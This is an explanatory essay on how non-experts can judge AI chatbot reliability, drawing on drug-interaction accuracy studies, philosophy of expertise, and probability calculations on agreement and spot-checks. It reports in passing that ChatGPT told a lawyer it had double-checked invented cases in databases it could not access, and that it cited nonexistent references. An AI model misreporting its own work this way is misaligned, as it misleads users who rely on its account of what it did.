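# How non-experts can judge whether an AI system is reliable

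## The non-expert's problem when an AI answers

People ask AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT about medicines, contracts and tax mostly because they do not know the answers, so they can seldom tell whether a reply is right. A non-expert, or novice, is someone who cannot judge answers in a field from their own knowledge of it, as a heart surgeon cannot with roofing. Novices can still check how often a source was right before, whether other sources agree, what it cites, who vouches for it and who profits. This is indirect evidence, meaning evidence about the source of a claim rather than its subject. Philosophers have argued about its worth since Plato. How much of it applies to AI systems, and whether ordinary users use it, are newer questions.

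Pharmacists at Long Island University gave the free version of ChatGPT 39 questions that people had sent to the university's drug information service in 2022 and 2023. They judged ten of the answers satisfactory, according to the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists' *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* (2023). One question was whether Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, interacts with verapamil, a blood-pressure medicine. ChatGPT's answer was that no interactions had been reported, but taking the two together can lower blood pressure too far.

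Suppose a patient gets that reply at home. She can confirm that it deals with the two drugs on her shelf. If it cites an article, she can search for the title. Eight of the 39 replies came with references, and all eight included some that do not exist. The pharmacology is harder for her to check. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which strongly inhibits CYP3A, an enzyme that breaks down many other drugs, so those drugs can build up in the body. The US Food and Drug Administration warns prescribers of this in a box at the top of its *Highlights of Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* (2025). Pfizer, the manufacturer, lists calcium channel blockers, the class that includes verapamil, as the second most commonly reported group in serious interactions. To work out the danger for herself, the patient would need to know how her body clears verapamil and how much more of it she can tolerate. She also could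 not confirm "no interactions reported" from any single page, though one page could refute it, because the claim covers a whole literature.

A claim is checkable for a given person if she can test it herself, and uncheckable otherwise. Which claims are checkable depends on the person, since a pharmacist could settle the verapamil question in a minute. Most replies contain several subclaims, which are statements that someone could test separately, and the checkable ones often appear right next to uncheckable ones.

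Chatbots have improved since 2023, which has changed the problem but not removed it. Reliability is how often a source is right on a stated kind of question, so a figure for one kind may not hold for another. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, found that Microsoft's Copilot averaged 88.7% accuracy on questions about 50 common medicines. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* scored answers to patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs statement by statement, and reports 92.7% accuracy for Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. A patient who has had twenty good answers from such a system still gets no warning when the next one is bad.

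Those scores also do not carry over to harder questions. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for serious interactions only. It produced 726 alerts. UpToDate, the reference tool, lists no interaction for 349 of these, and the model missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major. UpToDate can be wrong too. Some of the study's figures also seem inconsistent, because it reports a median of zero interactions per patient in UpToDate but a serious one in 84 of the 101 patients, so only the broad picture is safe to take from it. Most of the errors here look like false alarms, unlike ChatGPT's failure to mention a real danger with verapamil.

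### The problem before computers

In Plato's *Charmides* (in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1927), Socrates and Critias discuss whether there could be a "science of science", a general skill of telling who has knowledge and who lacks it. Socrates grants that it might exist but asks how it would help someone test a man who says he is a doctor. The tester would have to judge whether what the man says and does about health and disease is right. Only another doctor, who has the least need for the test, can judge that, so the general skill can't separate a doctor from a pretender.

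Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from much the same problem but reaches a more reassuring conclusion. A layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. Hardwig holds that this makes the layman's belief rational even if he has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and would not understand the results. He thought it absurd to deny this, because people's beliefs would then become less rational the more their society knew. But the layman can do little to check the expert. A patient who asks the right questions might catch the more obvious quacks, but asking other doctors about his own only lengthens the chain of people he relies on. Hardwig also thought that the layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and counts a good reason to trust an expert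 as evidence. If so, the remaining question is how good such evidence can get.

By 1991 Hardwig was calling a layman's trust in experts at least partly "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought the word conceded too much to the sceptic. He asked whether novices, "while remaining novices", can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts to believe. The proviso shuts off the obvious remedy of going away and learning the subject. Goldman names five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

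- the arguments that the experts put forward
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

He calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Statements outside the field, which the novice may be able to check, he calls exoteric.

A Cambridge dissertation, *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, applies Goldman's question to AI, asking how a user can justify believing a system's output without becoming an expert in the field. It points out that an explanation detailed enough to prove the answer is likely to be too hard for a novice to follow. Goldman's novice hears two experts contradict each other, so he knows there is something to decide, whereas the patient with the verapamil gets a single reply that nothing contradicts. *Epistemic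 Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) draws on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant needs both competence and a sign of it that the inquirer can detect and use. A chatbot could be highly competent about drugs and still give the patient no such sign.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. To answer a question, it starts with the question, adds a likely next word or piece of a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers set the probabilities in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust the model until its probabilities fit the patterns in a very large body of text. During post-training, they adjust it further, partly by using people's ratings, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. The model doesn't look up the answer unless developers have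 added a search tool.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; three of the four authors work at OpenAI) explains why the procedure produces plausible falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. Spelling follows patterns, and so does the form of a sentence that gives someone's birthday, but the date itself does not. A model can therefore learn the form perfectly and still have no basis for the date, and the sentence it writes looks exactly like a true one.

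They turn this into a bound by comparing two tasks: producing statements, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and false statements into the right piles. In simplified notation:

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. A well-calibrated source is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For facts with no pattern, the error rate in sorting valid statements from false ones is near one half, and the bound then implies an error rate close to one in producing statements. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays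 appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These results assume that the training text has no errors, but real text does contain them.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

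People's ratings add to the effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and it describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Both could be true, but a reasonable probability estimate inside the model doesn't help the patient if the answer she reads doesn't convey it.

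Many systems now search before they answer. In retrieval, software searches the web or a chosen collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from these passages and links to them, so it can draw on more than its training and the user can open the sources. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of experiments on AI advice, say that sources help users by making answers take less effort to check. The user still has to do the checking. A link to the FDA's fact sheet would change "these drugs interact" to "this document says that these drugs interact", which the patient can test by reading the document. She would still have to work out whether "strong CYP3A inhibitor" applies to her own tablets. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also covers models that search,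 so retrieval does not eliminate plausible errors.

### What changes when the expert is a machine

A human expert's profession usually shows the limits of their expertise, and few people would ask a cardiologist about a lease. A chatbot answers questions about leases, the heart drug verapamil and roofing in the same tone. Because AI capability is uneven across tasks, a good answer about the lease is weak evidence that the chatbot's answer about the drug is reliable.

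An AI system also has no career to damage and no licence for a board to withdraw. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes how people normally assess a published scientific claim by its source and its authors' backgrounds, while experts judge their colleagues' trustworthiness largely face to face. None of these checks works well on a model. But the user can ask about the organisation behind it, and so can a court. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had told a customer.

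An AI system's track record also goes out of date quickly. A surgeon's results from last year still describe the same person, but developers replace models within months and can keep the same product name. Ceylan and colleagues ran their queries over two weeks in September 2025. They could not see the model's exact identifier, so they could not confirm that it had stayed the same even during those two weeks. Their results appeared a year later.

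Fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge when the answer comes from an AI. Even in people it is unreliable, and Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. But a person who talks easily about enzyme inhibition has probably studied it. A language model can write technical prose equally easily on any subject, and its wrong answers can be as confident and coherent as its right ones.

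A chatbot gives the novice one advantage, because she can question it for as long as she likes. She can repeat or reword her question, start a fresh conversation, or ask for the case against the answer. Anyone who asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday would have seen its answers change and learnt that it was guessing, even without knowing the date. I suspect most people ask only once, and then small differences in wording can matter a good deal. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two study participants who reported the same symptoms, a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, in slightly different words. In one case, the chatbot treated the problem as minor. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than inconsistent ones, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

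### Doubting, checking and acting

Scepticism about an AI's answer, verification of it and reliance on it are easy to confuse. Blanchard and colleagues define scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking, verification as checking it against one or more other sources, and reliance as letting it affect a decision. The patient might doubt the reply about verapamil and take both drugs anyway, because it is late and the pharmacy has closed. She might reject the reply on a hunch, without checking it. Or she might look up a cited article, find that it exists, and feel reassured although it contains nothing about verapamil. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish attempted from successful verification.

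They also distinguish two reasons a user might be sceptical. One is something in the reply, such as a contradiction or a clash with what the user already knows. The other is knowing that a type of content, such as medical guidance or citations, is more error-prone or carries higher stakes. When a false answer reads as smoothly as a true one, the reply gives a novice little help, so she depends more on knowing which topics deserve a check. None of the studies in the review varied the topic to see whether people check more on risky ones.

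Nearly all of those studies measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly, which limits what we can conclude from them. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A participant who rejected every answer would reject all the wrong ones without distinguishing them from the right ones.

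## Philosophical arguments about choosing whom to trust

Goldman compares a novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on people who claim to know a subject. Scientists can judge one another more easily because they can start from their own opinions. If a colleague is right about what they already know, they have some reason to trust that colleague on the rest. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none he is confident enough to use.

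### The five sources

An expert's argument can justify a novice's belief directly or indirectly. Justification is direct when the novice has good grounds for the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This seldom happens, because most of the premises are specialist claims that he cannot judge. Indirect justification comes from how the debate between experts goes. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her rival offers, and the rival never answers hers. The novice cannot tell whether her answers are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that she knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from mere skill at debating. He also gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, since they suggest that the speaker has met the objection before. His warning about well-coached witnesses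 applies here, and the problem is worst where people pay for a convincing manner, as they do in court.

Counting the experts who agree with a claim can mislead a novice. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own word. Goldman also proves this with probability theory. Another expert's agreement helps only if she might have caught a mistake, for example by running her own experiment or by listening to her colleague's reasons and trying to refute them. Goldman says he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

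Goldman treats appraisals, such as degrees, licences and ratings, as another form of agreement. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental, so a credential is worth no more than the examiners' own knowledge. American courts relied on a similar idea from 1923, admitting scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in its field, until a 1993 Supreme Court decision made general acceptance one of four criteria. Goldman also cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

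A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than anything else on the list. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying, because a company can choose which studies to pay for. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because the colleagues who might have pointed it out have it too.

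Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but scoring an expert's past answers would seem to require the very knowledge the novice lacks. He answers that a claim can be uncheckable at one time and checkable at another. His example is the claim that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone outdoors there on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes claims of this sort and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she has some special way of knowing, even if they have no idea what it is.

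Novices can judge repairs in the same way. A driver who could not have said what was wrong with his car can see that it runs again after the mechanic has worked on it. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a drug that works from tens of thousands. Goldman admits that novices seldom have a record of such successes available, and a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to compile one.

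### Levy's objection

Later philosophers built on this list. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses two of them before rejecting the project. Elizabeth Anderson (2011) wrote about democracies, where citizens have to decide questions that only experts understand. She held that citizens have a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. Her main addition is a ranking of credentials, in which a doctorate outranks a master's degree, active researchers outrank people who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. She thought a simple web search would find most of this information. She saw the main problem as people's failure to use the criteria, so she proposed more contact across party lines and exposure to a wider range of information.

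Johnny Brennan (2020) is more guarded. He recommends that people examine how they judge experts and try to get better at it. He also notes that it is hard to tell when an expert has strayed outside his field. His example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that human activity causes climate change. Brennan counts Happer as an outsider but asks how a novice could know that. Levy thinks the problem is even harder, because climate science employs physicists.

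Levy agrees that these are the right criteria and that people already use them, but he denies that novices can use them to discover that they trust the wrong people. A lobbyist well trained in debating will often out-argue a scientist with no such training. Climate contrarians admit that most scientists disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink. To assess that charge, a novice would need to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another, which varies between specialities. If the novice points to the contrarians' funding, they reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Both sides also have people with strong credentials, such as Frederick Seitz, who publicly supported the contrarians and had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Even the mechanic's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a driver who knows that his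 new brake pads work still can't tell whether the old ones needed replacing.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside her own field, and they regard such judgments as unreliable. According to Levy, a novice who tries to settle which expert is right does the same thing with even less knowledge to draw on. In practice, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its professors or from a newspaper to the people it quotes. A Fox News viewer and a *New York Times* reader both reason this way from different starting points, so checking credentials more carefully would not change either one's mind.

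This is a serious objection, but Levy's examples are mostly long public disputes, and several involve people with money and a motive to imitate expertise. He explains this choice of examples when he says of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". That concedes a good deal to Goldman, because it implies that the criteria settle many questions, such as whether astronomers can predict eclipses, so quickly that no dispute is left for philosophers to study. Levy also allows that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding the answer, because the judge can build on whatever both sides accept.

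Goldman's reply is limited because the novice still has to trust the medical journal that reports the 38% and 5% in the drug example. Most evidence about experts also comes from other people. Goldman claims to offer only partial help, and says his list gives no algorithm for settling every case. The two philosophers seem to differ mainly over how much of a novice's trust rests on what he has seen for himself.

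### Who vouches for the voucher

A novice who asks a second expert whether to trust the first needs a reason to trust the second, and so on. Levy says that appealing to "meta-experts", or experts on who is an expert, only raises the same question about the meta-experts. People who disagree about which scientists to believe usually also disagree about whom to trust to judge scientists.

Goldman answers that the chain can end at a record the novice has checked. Astronomers who predict eclipses correctly also train students and assess colleagues. The novice can reasonably think that the students have learned similar things and that the assessments are some evidence of the colleagues' competence. One group's visible record can therefore give the novice reason to trust a much larger number of people they have never tested.

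An expert's track record gives weaker support for trusting the people they train or certify as the chain from one expert to the next grows longer. If three links each hold nine times in ten, and they fail independently, the whole chain holds only about seven times in ten. Goldman notes that some experts teach better than others or set stricter standards for those they certify, so a novice would also want to know about the training. The record also has to concern the right subject, since success at predicting eclipses is little evidence that an astronomer is right about the origin of the universe, and some fields never produce a result that an outsider can see.

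The patient who asked ChatGPT about Paxlovid and verapamil has probably never checked a pharmacologist's predictions. If she calls a pharmacist instead, she relies on a licence and on a licensing system she knows mostly by hearsay, much as Levy describes. But she may also have taken antibiotics that cleared up an infection, or watched a relative recover after an operation. These are results in Goldman's sense, and they give her some reason to trust medicine in general but very little reason to trust one pharmacist over another.

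Levy would rather change novices' surroundings than instruct them. When buyers and sellers stopped knowing each other personally, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation. He wants similar institutions for information, so that reliable sources become easier to see than charlatans. Someone would have to run these institutions, and novices would have to decide whether to trust those people, so the regress would recur. Levy acknowledges the danger of giving governments or companies that much power.

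### Whether an AI system can be an expert

The philosopher Rico Hauswald asks how a person should choose between two AI systems in a field she does not know. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, calls this a near-identical counterpart to Goldman's question about choosing between two human experts. The Cambridge dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* argues that an answer for human experts should apply at least partly to AI, because both experts and AI systems can reach conclusions that the person asking could not reach alone and sometimes could not follow.

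Philosophical arguments about whom to trust are hard to apply to AI partly because philosophers usually define experts and testimony in terms of beliefs and intentions, which today's AI systems probably lack. Bell reports that Hauswald widens the definition of an epistemic authority to include anything that indicates the truth strongly enough for a person to adopt the view it supports. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Widening the definition also wouldn't show that advice about choosing between doctors works for choosing between chatbots.

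Bell proposes to reason about an AI system as if it were a human informant, while remembering that it is not one. A conclusion about people then carries over to the machine on three conditions, which Bell adapts from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

- the person and the machine share certain observable features
- in the person, those features are what produce or justify the property of interest, such as deserving to be believed
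- no known difference between them would break that connection in the machine

On this basis, Bell says that consensus, track record and bias all matter for AI systems, because each bears on whether a source is likely to be right. The method seems sound, but Bell passes over the last condition rather quickly. Bell lists training data and developers' later adjustments among the AI features with no human counterpart, and either could break the connection between these factors and being right. For example, two models that learned from much the same text might agree for that reason alone.

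*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposite view, that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions. It argues that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that these systems do not show. But a person who has properly adopted an AI system can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be an expert. A hospital pharmacist working with a system she knows well might form such a hybrid. This helps a patient who can reach the pharmacist, but a patient using a chatbot at home would herself be the human part of the hybrid.

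Grundmann argues in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* that someone can be an expert without understanding. His example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann thinks lay people should have deferred to him. But he does not think that giving right answers is enough to make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend who is a famous mathematician and answers any question at once. Passing on the friend's true answers does not make Max a mathematician. A chatbot that only repeated its sources would resemble Max.

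For someone who just wants the right answer, though, Max is nearly as good as his friend, provided that he passes the answers on accurately. The patient needs to know how often the chatbot is right about drug interactions, which she could know without deciding whether it is an expert. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, finds that language models can count as credible experts in limited circumstances, but also thinks that automatic trust in them is unjustified according to the main philosophical theories of testimony.

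### How much weight to give an AI's answer

Some philosophers hold that a person facing a superior authority should replace her own reasons with its verdict, a view called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) sets out the case for applying this view to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and its user 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the system will be right in about 93% of cases, so the user will usually make things worse by siding with herself.

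Lange nevertheless rejects the view. An authority may have missed a reason that the user knows about, and a system with an impressive record tempts people to assume that it has already taken everything into account. It also shows no hesitation that might warn them. A user who gives up her own reasons for an output that comes with none has little left to reason from if the output is wrong. Lange therefore treats the output as one heavy item in the user's total evidence. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

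- the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved itself
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a person or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees
- she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Otherwise she defers. That default makes Lange's view closer to preemptionism than the phrase "total evidence" suggests, since the two views would often recommend the same thing. They differ most clearly when the user has information that the system lacks. If the patient has poor kidney function and did not mention it, she has a good reason not to defer yet, and she can mention it and ask again. Her general sense that the answer is wrong would be a much weaker reason.

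The other three situations are harder for her to recognise. It is unclear which subjects a general chatbot has been validated on, and she may not hear about its recurring errors. Lange also assumes that the user has correctly recognised the system as an authority, and does not explain how she would do so. He thinks few current systems would easily qualify. Narrow tools for reading medical images come closest, when they have passed clinical trials and work alongside doctors who can question odd results. So his rule does not require the patient to defer to her chatbot.

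### Which of the five sources carry over to machines

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), argues that most of the methods people use to judge claims they read online don't work on chatbots. He says that a chatbot has only a model of language, with nothing to connect it to the world. He recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that it had double-checked the cases in legal databases, which it couldn't access. Parts of the article are dated, since its main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and many chatbots can now search for a source and link to it, but other parts of the argument don't depend on the model's age.

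Judging a source by its arguments works poorly for chatbots, except where the user can check a premise. Magnus asked ChatGPT about an obscure idea in philosophy, the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A user can tell from the thesis's name that this is wrong. Such a check can expose a bad answer, but passing it is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Dialectical superiority, or performing better in a debate, is an even poorer guide because, as Magnus also argues, a chatbot's fluency is such weak evidence of knowledge. If a user had two chatbots debate until one ran out of replies, the result would probably be little help in judging which was right, since a model can generate some reply to almost any objection.

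Magnus also doubts the value of agreement, arguing that someone who consults several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is hardly better off than someone who asks once. This seems too strong, because disagreement can reveal an error, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. When chatbots agree, Goldman would ask whether one would have avoided the other's mistake, and a user usually can't tell. A chatbot's answer and a pharmacist's reference work are more likely to be independent of each other. Magnus asks why anyone with access to better sources would bother with the chatbot. One reason is that a patient may not know to look up ritonavir until the chatbot mentions it.

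Appraisal by experts is easier to apply to AI systems, because a tester can question a model much as an examiner questions a student. But a pass is weaker evidence of what else the model knows. An examiner can assume that a student who passes a pharmacology exam also knows much of what the exam left out, since the student learned the subject as a whole. Nobody can assume this about a language model without testing it. A model can also change after the test. Magnus adds that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developers may have improved it generally or may have fixed only that answer. The patient also still has to decide whether to trust the tester.

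Judging an AI system's interests means considering the company behind it. Lange suggests that AI systems might have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts, because they work without social or economic pressure. Although a chatbot has no reputation to protect, its developer has products to sell and decides how to train it. Bell treats the improper exclusion of material from the training data as the counterpart to an expert's bias, but this doesn't cover the company's motives. The patient can easily find out who owns a chatbot, but not whether ownership has affected an answer, partly because companies keep many details of training secret.

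Track records can in principle help users judge AI systems too, and Goldman's eclipse example has everyday equivalents. A user can see whether the chatbot's formula works in her spreadsheet or its advice unjams the printer. Levy similarly says that he doesn't understand how ChatGPT functions but can easily tell when it has broken down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. This detects only breakdowns, and the chatbot that gave the false reply about verapamil would have seemed to the patient to be working normally.

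A source's record must also predict its next answer, and Magnus's best argument concerns this requirement. People often test a source on what they already know and then trust it a little further. This is sensible with a person, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the tester's did. But ChatGPT could describe the much-discussed "argument from inductive risk" quite well and then go badly wrong about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which appears under that name in only a handful of papers. A reader who tested the chatbot on the familiar argument would have gained confidence just before getting the bad answer. We can't tell from one obscure label and one old model how often this happens, and newer systems may well do better. But people tend to know the widely discussed parts of a subject, which are also the parts a model has seen most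 often in training, so their spot-checks may fall mostly on the questions that are easiest for it.

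## The probability value of track records, spot-checks and agreement

Probability theory can show how much a second opinion, a few successful checks or a good average should raise a novice's confidence, but the results depend heavily on assumptions she can rarely confirm. The examples use invented accuracy figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Agreement

Suppose the patient asks two chatbots whether she can safely take her two drugs together, and both answer yes. Assume that each is right 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and that she initially thought the two answers equally likely. After one yes, the odds that the combination is safe are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so she should be 80% confident.

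The value of the other yes depends on how the two systems' errors are related. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, X the first system's endorsement and Y the second's. The ratio for both endorsements together is:

P(X given H) / P(X given not-H) × P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)

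The factor after the multiplication sign is what the second system adds. If that system is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true, the factor equals 1 and the patient has learned nothing new. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Even a source that repeats only 40% of the first one's claims adds no evidence if it repeats true and false claims at the same rate.

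If the two chatbots err independently, the second yes multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If instead, when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, the second chatbot agrees with 90% of the first one's correct yeses and 60% of its wrong ones. Its yes then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, making them 6 to 1, or 86%.

| When one system is wrong, how often is the other wrong too? | Confidence after both say yes |
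|---|---|
| Always | 80% |
| 60% of the time | 86% |
| 20% of the time (independent errors) | 94% |
| Never | 100% |

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* helps explain the bottom row by pointing out that two sources with complementary skills can be worth more together than two independent ones. If they are never wrong about the same thing, they can agree only when both are right. Few real pairs will meet that condition, though a chatbot and a pharmacist may come closer than two chatbots.

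These percentages also depend on how likely the patient thought the claim was before asking. If she started at 10%, two independent endorsements would raise her confidence to 64%, while two from sources that share 60% of their errors would raise it to 40%. An endorsement is also weaker evidence if the system tends to say yes. A system that endorsed every true claim and 40% of false ones would be right 80% of the time on an equal mix of true and false claims, but its endorsement of a claim from that mix would justify only 71% confidence.

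Agreement between two systems can be stronger evidence on an open-ended question than on a yes-or-no question, where two systems that are both wrong necessarily give the same answer. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, two systems that err independently will seldom give the same one. If each is right 80% of the time, an answer they agree on is correct about 99% of the time. This advantage shrinks if one wrong answer is much more likely than the rest, as a popular misconception would be.

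The patient cannot measure the chatbots' independence by counting how often they agree, because two accurate sources will often agree by both being right. The relevant test is conditional independence, which means that once the truth is known, one source's answer gives no further information about the other's. Barnett gives the example of a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly. Her students get the same questions wrong even if none of them copies.

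Barnett's most extreme example involves people who judge the sex of chickens. Dawn uses a method based on head movements, while millions of others use one based on the bird's strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If Dawn says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. This holds even if the millions each discovered their method separately, because anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted all the others.

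An occasional disagreement doesn't prove independence either. Barnett imagines a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six and is still right more often than not. But someone who already knows her answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so some of the variation between two chatbots' answers could be this kind of noise.

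Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective, both of which people call independence. Two chatbots from rival companies plausibly decide autonomously, since neither sees the other's answer, but they may not have different perspectives if their training data overlap.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between experts may assume there is none and side with the majority. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often share influences. Goldman's objection seems even more persuasive for language models, although only measurement can show how much their errors overlap. If every system gives the same wrong answer to a tenth of all questions, the majority answer can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many systems the user asks.

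### Whether followers add evidence

Goldman concludes from his formula that, as a general principle, someone who knows that two opinions are totally non-independent should let only one of them sway her. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that this is not generally true and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they actually measure how much it is rational to believe on given evidence. A novice who learns that sensible people follow a certain expert may reasonably think better of that expert.

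Coady gives the example of a weather forecaster whose followers know nothing about meteorology and believe whatever she predicts. They follow her because they know how her past forecasts turned out, so they may be good at choosing forecasters. A newcomer who hears them repeat tomorrow's forecast therefore has more reason to believe it than if he had heard it only from her.

A small calculation suggests that Coady is right about the principle and that Goldman's formula still holds. In this example, a weather forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or a guesser (right 50% of the time), so her yes-or-no forecast has a 70% chance of being right. A follower vets forecasters and ends up repeating 90% of the good ones and 30% of the guessers. If he repeats her forecast, the chance that she is good rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the forecast is right rises to 80%.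 Although he hasn't studied the weather himself, his agreement adds evidence by Goldman's own test, because true forecasts are more likely than false ones to come from the good forecasters he tends to repeat.

Barnett reaches a similar result in a reply to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who also denies that dependent opinions are worthless. If a student checks that his neighbour is reliable and then copies her answer, only his check counts. Someone who already knew about the check would learn nothing more from the copied answer.

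A hospital that tests several chatbots and adopts one is the kind of follower Coady describes, and its choice is some evidence for the chatbot's answers. A friend who uses the same chatbot because it came with his phone adds almost nothing. The patient would have to find out why people rely on a system before she could learn much from how many do. Coady also discusses information cascades, in which people copy those who went before them, and says they reveal an important truth that Goldman's principle "gestures toward". The resulting defence of going by the numbers is qualified.

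### Spot-checks

When a reply contains 20 claims and two are false, a user who checks five at random will probably miss both. The probability that both are among the 15 she doesn't check is 15/20 × 14/19, or 55%, so she has a 45% chance of catching at least one. She would need to check 14 claims to raise that chance above 90%. If only one claim is false, she has a 25% chance of catching it by checking five.

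This assumes that she recognises every false claim she examines. If she recognises only 70% of them, her chance of catching at least one falls from 45% to 32%.

Five clean checks should therefore reassure her only a little. Suppose she thought the reply was equally likely to have two false claims or none. Five clean checks would lower the chance that it had two from 50% to 36%, whereas one failed check would rule out the possibility that it had none.

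Larger samples can support a general estimate of the error rate. A user who finds no errors in 30 randomly chosen claims can say with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below about 10%. This means that if the true rate were 10% or more, she would get such a clean result at most about 4% of the time. When no errors are found, the rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of claims checked. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks, which few people will do.

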